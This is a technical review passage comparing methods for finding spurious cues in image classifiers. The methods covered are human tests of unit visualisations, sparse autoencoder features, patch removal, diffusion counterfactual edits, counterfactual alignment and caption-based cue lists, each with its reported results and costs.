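Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, used crowd workers to test nine vision models, including a standard ResNet-50 and a robust one. For each model, they drew 84 units at random from many layers. Workers saw nine reference images that activate a unit strongly and nine that activate it weakly, then chose which of two new photographs activates it strongly. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time. The reference images were ImageNet photographs in one version of the task and synthetic pictures from the climbing procedure in the other.

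With photographs, workers were right about 80% of the time for every model, and most differences between models were not statistically significant. With synthetic pictures, the robust ResNet-50 did significantly better than the standard one. It also beat every other model tested this way except GoogLeNet, an older network for which researchers had tuned the procedure. But even for the robust model, photographs helped workers far more than synthetic pictures did.

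Adversarial training thus improves the generated images, as Engstrom and colleagues had found by eye, but seems to do little for the photographs. This weakens the case for robust features, because the workers who labelled Salient ImageNet often mentioned the highlighted regions of the photographs and hardly ever mentioned the feature attacks. However, the task differs from an audit because it included no heatmaps and did not require anyone to name a cue.

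The task was also easy, because the new photographs were among those that activate the unit most and least. When Zimmermann and colleagues used slightly less extreme photographs, accuracy fell sharply for a standard ResNet-50 and a CLIP version of it. With synthetic pictures, accuracy was close to chance. People who can recognise the photographs that activate a neuron most may therefore know little about how it responds to other photographs. The same may be true of robust neurons, which the harder test didn't include.

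Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found a flaw in the task. They replaced the strongly activating reference images with images from the middle of the ranking, which carry almost no information about the unit. Workers should then have scored about 50%, but they scored 60.0% for the ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, presumably by ruling out the photograph that resembled the weakly activating images. The ResNet-50 had the higher raw score, 83% against 80%, but the transformer scored about 27 points above its baseline, compared with 23 for the ResNet-50. Nobody ran this control on the robust ResNet-50, so its advantage over the standard one could be larger or smaller than it appears.

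### Sparse autoencoders

Single neurons can also be hard to interpret because one neuron may respond to several unrelated patterns. A sparse autoencoder is an extra layer that represents a network's activations using many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers train it after training the network, which stays unchanged.

The recent work mostly concerns vision transformers. A typical one cuts a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 patches and represents each patch by a vector, called a token. Each layer adds its results to the tokens, and researchers call this running total the residual stream. If $a$ is the vector for one patch at some layer, a common type of sparse autoencoder computes

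$$z=\mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(a-b)\big),\qquad \hat a=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b$$

The matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ turns the vector, minus a learned offset $b$, into a much longer list of numbers. TopK keeps the $k$ largest and sets the others to zero. The matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$ then computes an approximation $\hat a$ of the original vector $a$ from the few that remain, and training makes $\hat a$ as close to $a$ as possible. Each entry of $z$ is a feature. In most of the models that Colin and colleagues studied, the autoencoder had 7,680 features, with at most 38 active for any patch.

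Suppose a layer has two neurons but represents three patterns. Graffiti produces the activations (1, 0), wheels (0, 1) and containers (0.7, 0.7). Someone inspecting each neuron separately would find that the first responds to graffiti and containers, and the second to wheels and containers. An autoencoder with three features can assign one to each pattern. Principal components could not do this, because they must be at right angles to each other and two neurons allow only two such directions.

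In the same example, faint graffiti beside a faint wheel could also produce (0.7, 0.7), and an autoencoder that allows one active feature would wrongly describe the patch as a container. The reconstruction also always loses some information, and a cue in the lost part has no feature for an auditor to find.

### The graffiti feature for "freight car"

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) uses these features to trace a prediction back through a standard transformer. The researchers trained autoencoders at every layer and kept only those that explained more than 85% of the variance. Analyzing a single photograph then takes four steps.

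1. The engineer chooses a class. The score $m$ to be explained is that class's logit minus the average logit of all classes.
2. In the last layer, the program keeps the few features that contribute most to this score.
3. In the layer before, it keeps the features with the most influence on those it has already kept, and it continues in this way to the first layer.
4. A person names the features by looking at the images and patches that activate them most.

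The program estimates the influence of a feature $u$ through a later feature $d$ as

$$I(u\to d)=\frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\,\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\,(u-u')$$

where $u'$ is the median activation of $u$ over the dataset. Suppose a graffiti feature is 4 above its median, each unit of it raises a later "freight car" feature by 0.5, and each unit of that raises the score by 0.6. The influence is then 4 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.2.

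For a photograph of a freight car with graffiti, the researchers kept three features per layer. The last layer contained a feature for freight cars, and the layer before it contained features for graffiti, containers and wheels that fed into it. Containers and wheels belong to a freight car, but graffiti is a spurious cue.

The noisy gradients of standard models are a problem here too, so the researchers corrected the gradient calculation instead of training a robust model. They measured how much of the class score the selected features could reproduce alone, averaged over selections of different sizes. For the standard transformer, the correction raised this share from 74.2% to 94.1%. With single neurons instead of autoencoder features, the share was 61.4% even after the correction.

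To test whether the transformer uses the spurious features, the researchers switched them off in seven classes for which Neuhaus and colleagues had reported a cue. They measured accuracy on ordinary photographs and the mean AUC, which compares photographs of the object with photographs that show only the cue. For comparison, they also applied SpuFix, the correction based on a robust model's components.

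| | Accuracy | Mean AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Original transformer | 0.849 | 0.854 |
| Spurious features switched off | 0.848 | 0.904 |
| SpuFix | 0.848 | 0.917 |

Switching off one feature per class, each found in a single photograph, closed about a third of the gap to a perfect AUC. This is good evidence that the features affect the transformer's own predictions, because the intervention changes the transformer itself and the test uses unaltered photographs.

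The small average loss of accuracy could still mean a large loss in the seven classes, because it amounts to about 50 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs and those classes have only 350 between them. Several classes can also depend on the same internal feature, so switching it off to repair one may harm another, whereas SpuFix changes only the logit of the class being repaired.

The researchers also knew which classes had a cue and chose a photograph that contained it. An auditor without this knowledge would have to examine many photographs. Each analysis takes only a few seconds to compute, but a person then has up to 33 features to name, three in each of 11 layers.

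### Can people read autoencoder features?

In the residual replacement model study, the researchers and 16 people from outside the field rated features and neurons without knowing which was which. Both groups judged the features more interpretable than the neurons at every layer. Like those in Barlow's survey, these ratings don't show whether people named the features correctly.

Colin and colleagues used two harder tests. They showed participants a synthetic picture of a feature, nine photographs that activate it strongly and the corresponding heatmaps. In the first test, participants clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph. The location score is 100 for a click on the point with the highest activation and 50 for a click on a point with average activation. In the second test, participants described the feature in their own words. The plausibility score is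 the similarity, measured with CLIP, between the description and image regions that activate the feature. Descriptions of unrelated features score 0.19. The agreement score is the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature.

The study covered six transformers and analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 people. ViT-S and ViT-B learned from class labels, CLIP and SigLIP from captions, and the two DINO models from images alone.

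| Model | Location | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | 86 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

People can therefore locate features well in an ordinary supervised transformer that has had no adversarial training. But sparse autoencoders don't make every model equally easy to interpret. Participants were most confident about DINOv2, although it had the lowest scores for location and agreement, so an auditor's confidence is a poor sign that they have named a feature correctly.

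Models whose features are active in small, well-defined regions scored higher, with a rank correlation of 0.91 between this property and the location score. The estimate is rough because it comes from only six models, but it suggests a problem for audits, since many spurious cues, such as water, sky or a blurred background, fill large parts of a photograph. Features for these cues may be harder to interpret than features for an ear or a wheel. Colin and colleagues also left out features that were active on more than 10% of patches, so their scores don't cover the most widespread features.

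None of the six models was adversarially trained, and the two human studies used different tasks, so the studies' scores can't show whether autoencoder features of a standard model are easier to interpret than the neurons of a robust one.

### Deleting one patch at a time

Kang's patch-removal method doesn't require anyone to name features. A transformer can process any number of tokens, so the method leaves out each of the image's 196 patches in turn and measures how much the probability of the correct class falls. Unlike covering a patch with noise or a grey square, leaving it out adds nothing unfamiliar to the image.

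The program uses ImageNet's hand-drawn bounding boxes to decide whether an influential token is part of the object. The average score divides the average influence of tokens outside the box by the average inside it, and the maximum score divides the largest influence outside by the largest inside. Suppose the most influential token outside the box is in a watermark, and deleting it lowers the probability of "otter" by 0.2, while deleting the most influential token on the animal lowers it by 0.1. The maximum score is then 2, but the average score may be well below 1 because most of the background has no effect.

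Kang left out 11,221 validation photographs in which the rectangle around the object covers almost the whole image. The main comparison uses 26,317 photographs that all three transformers classified correctly. The three have the same architecture, but the average maximum score was 0.64 for the supervised transformer and 0.68 for MAE, which first learned to fill in missing patches, compared with 0.35 for DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2.

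"Space bar", "puck" and "ping-pong ball" had the three highest maximum scores in every model, between 2.56 and 4.99. Audits with robust features had already flagged "space bar" and "puck", so token removal picked out some of the same classes without a robust network.

However, the maximum score exaggerates the problem for small objects. If the influence of tokens were random, the most influential token would lie outside a 20-token rectangle in 90% of photographs (176/196), but outside a 140-token rectangle in only 29%. This explains part of the high score for a ping-pong ball. The rectangles are also sometimes wrong. In one photograph of a rapeseed field, the rectangle covers only a few plants, so the rest of the crop counts as background.

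Deleting single tokens can also miss cues that cover a large area. If water fills 80 patches and ten are enough for the transformer to recognise an otter, deleting any one patch changes almost nothing, so the water would get a low score even if the prediction depended on it entirely. Token removal is therefore better suited to watermarks and other small cues, and robust features to large ones such as water. Deleting patches in groups could reduce this problem, but someone would have to choose the groups.

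### Edited photographs

A counterfactual explanation shows how an image would have to change for a classifier to make a different prediction. If an edit towards "otter" adds water but no animal, the classifier probably treats water as evidence. *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability* states the task as a search for the change that makes the target class $t$ most probable within a fixed budget:

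$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le r}\;p_t(x+\delta)$$

Like the feature attack, this search needs a robust classifier. Boreiko and colleagues found that earlier edits often changed the background unnecessarily, so they chose a limit on the size of an edit that discourages this. They measure size by raising the absolute change in each colour value to the power 1.5, adding up the results and raising the sum to the power 2/3. Changing 100 colour values by 0.5 gives the same L2 length, 5, as changing 10,000 values by 0.05. Under the new measure the lengths are 10.8 and 23.2, so the limit favours a few large changes over many small ones. The edits revealed spurious cues for "granny smith", "white shark" and "tench" in a robust ResNet-50.

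*Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues, 2022) extended the idea to standard classifiers. The method uses a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise step by step. It adds noise to a photograph and then removes it in 100 steps. Each step shifts the image towards the target class while keeping it close to the original.

A standard classifier's gradient produced hardly any visible change, so Augustin and colleagues took the gradient of a robust classifier as well. If the two directions differ by more than 30 degrees, the program turns the robust one until they differ by exactly 30. When $v$ is the standard gradient scaled to length 1, and $n$ is the part of the robust gradient at right angles to it, also scaled to length 1, the new direction is

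$$u=\cos 30^\circ\,v+\sin 30^\circ\,n\approx0.87\,v+0.5\,n$$

Small steps along $u$ raise the standard classifier's score because $u$ points mostly along $v$. But following $v$ alone produces changes people can't see, and with angles of 15 degrees or less the edits often lacked features of the target class. The visible changes in the finished picture may therefore come largely from the robust classifier.

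Two later studies support this objection. *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) generated 100 edits and found that the two classifiers' gradients differed by more than 60 degrees in 97.73% of cases. It concluded that one can't attribute the edits to the standard classifier alone. *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) applied the procedure to a random classifier, whose gradients are meaningless, and the edits still moved towards the target class. It attributed this to the robust classifier's gradients.

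Augustin and colleagues defend the method by reporting that switching among three robust classifiers changed the edits only about as much as changing the random seed did. But the three may share the same cues, so this doesn't show that the content came from the standard classifier. When they edited photographs towards "white shark" and "tench", the robust ResNet-50 again revealed similar spurious cues, but two standard networks did so only in some cases. An engineer could repeat each edit with a random classifier and disregard any cue that still appears.

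Augustin and colleagues also asked 20 researchers to judge the edits. The researchers found meaningful features of the target class in 62.0% of the diffusion edits and 48.4% of the edits from Boreiko and colleagues' earlier method. But all these edits explained a robust classifier, without the second gradient, so the survey did not test edits that explain standard classifiers.

### Testing an edit on other classifiers

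Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment*, generate edits without a robust classifier. They use an autoencoder that compresses a photograph into a code $z_0$ and has a decoder $D$ to turn the code back into an image. The program changes the code instead of the pixels:

$$z_\lambda=z_0-\lambda\,\frac{\partial f_b(D(z_0))}{\partial z}$$

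Here $f_b$ is the audited classifier's probability for an attribute such as "smiling". The program increases $\lambda$ until this probability has fallen by 0.6 or begins to rise again. Because the decoder has learned to produce faces, the edit is more likely to change the mouth than to add invisible noise.

To measure what changed without relying on a person to recognise it, the program runs classifiers for other attributes on the images before and after the edit. It then divides the change in each classifier's output by the change in the audited classifier's output. If the audited "smiling" output falls from 0.9 to 0.3 and the "arched eyebrows" output falls from 0.8 to 0.5, the relative change is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. A value near 0 means the edit barely changed the second attribute.

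To check the method, Cohen and colleagues planted a bias by adding 0.3 times the output of an eyebrow classifier to that of a smile classifier. In their example image, the relative change for eyebrows rose from 0.01 to 0.97. The method detected the planted cue, but the value doesn't measure how strongly the classifier relies on it, because eyebrows accounted for only 0.3 × 0.97, or about 29%, of the fall in the biased classifier's output.

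The results can also differ from correlations in the data, and a dataset audit would have got two pairs of attributes wrong. "Male" and "big nose" were strongly correlated in the labels, yet edits for one hardly affected the other. The edits did link "pointy nose" and "smiling", which were only weakly correlated.

However, the method can only find links to attributes that already have a classifier, and these classifiers may themselves rely on spurious cues. The face classifiers in the study also shared every layer except the last. Engstrom and colleagues' objection to constrained visualisations also applies, because the autoencoder may be unable to reproduce a cue that the classifier uses, or may always change two attributes together.

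### Cue lists from captions

Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2024), in *Learning Robust Classifiers with Self-Guided Spurious Correlation Mitigation*, start with words. They note that earlier methods found cues in the neurons of robust models with limited human supervision, and they aim to remove the human work altogether. A vision-language model writes a caption for every training photograph, and a program collects the nouns and adjectives as candidate cues. For each class $c$ and candidate $a$, it compares the audited classifier's accuracy on photographs of the class with and without the candidate:

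$$\gamma=\tanh\left|\log\frac{\mathrm{acc}_{c,\,\text{with }a}}{\mathrm{acc}_{c,\,\text{without }a}}\right|$$

If the classifier recognises 95% of waterbirds with water in the caption and 60% of the others, the score is 0.43. The score is 0 if the two accuracies are equal. A cue that lowers accuracy also gets a high score, so this method can detect the negative gaps that Moayeri and colleagues found.

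The score has some of Barlow's weaknesses. It uses the training photographs, so a classifier that gets all of them right has a score of 0 for every cue. The score is also 0 if every photograph of a class contains the cue, because the researchers then assume that the cue is part of the object. Conversely, a beak visible in only some photographs of a bird could get a high score even though it is a core feature.

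Captions can introduce errors. Zheng and colleagues mention that a model may describe a lemon on a tree as a yellow bird. Captions are also unlikely to include a faint mark in an X-ray or a slight colour cast. However, they let an auditor search for a cue by name, which none of the neuron-based methods allows directly.

### What each approach requires

The table compares the approaches with an audit based on robust features. The figure of 250 million patches comes from multiplying the 1.28 million training photographs by the 196 patches per photograph that Colin and colleagues used for most models.

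| Approach | Access to the audited model | Computing | Human labour | Validation | Main blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust neurons or components | Predictions, plus features for a repair | Low once a robust network exists | 13 hours for one expert, about 310 for crowd workers | Noise and cue-only photographs | Cues that the robust network doesn't use |
| Sparse autoencoder features | Activations and gradients | Training on about 250 million patches, then seconds per photograph | Naming features | Switching features off in seven classes | Information lost in the reconstruction |
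| Token removal | Class probabilities with tokens deleted | 197 runs per photograph | Drawing rectangles, viewing maps | Agreement between models on the worst classes | Cues that cover many patches |
| Diffusion edits with a robust gradient | Gradients | About 50 seconds per edit | Viewing edits | Failed the test with a random classifier | Cues that only the standard model uses |
| Counterfactual alignment | Gradients | A few seconds per photograph | Judging which links are plausible | A planted bias | Attributes without a classifier |
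| Caption-based cue lists | Predictions | One caption and one prediction per photograph | Reviewing the list | Accuracy after retraining | Cues missing from captions, classes without errors |

In practice, the choice of method may depend on access to the model. An engineer who can only send photographs to a classifier and read its predictions can still use Barlow, cue-only photographs or a caption-based list, but not autoencoders or edits that need gradients. Labour matters more in a large audit. At 50 seconds per edit, making 50 diffusion edits for each of 1,000 classes would take a single graphics card about 29 days, and someone would then have to review 50,000 images.

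None of these studies compares how many unknown cues auditors find using robust features with how many they find using a newer tool. The closest comparison is the one with SpuFix on seven classes. The transformer's own features achieved 79% of SpuFix's gain in AUC, although they came from one photograph per class and SpuFix analyses all the training photographs. The newer approach therefore took less effort but was slightly less effective. The seven classes may not be typical, however, since SpuFix closed 43% of the gap to a perfect AUC on them but at most 21% for the standard models examined earlier. Both repairs also concerned cues that Neuhaus and colleagues had already found with a robust network, so the comparison doesn't show that an auditor could have found them without one.
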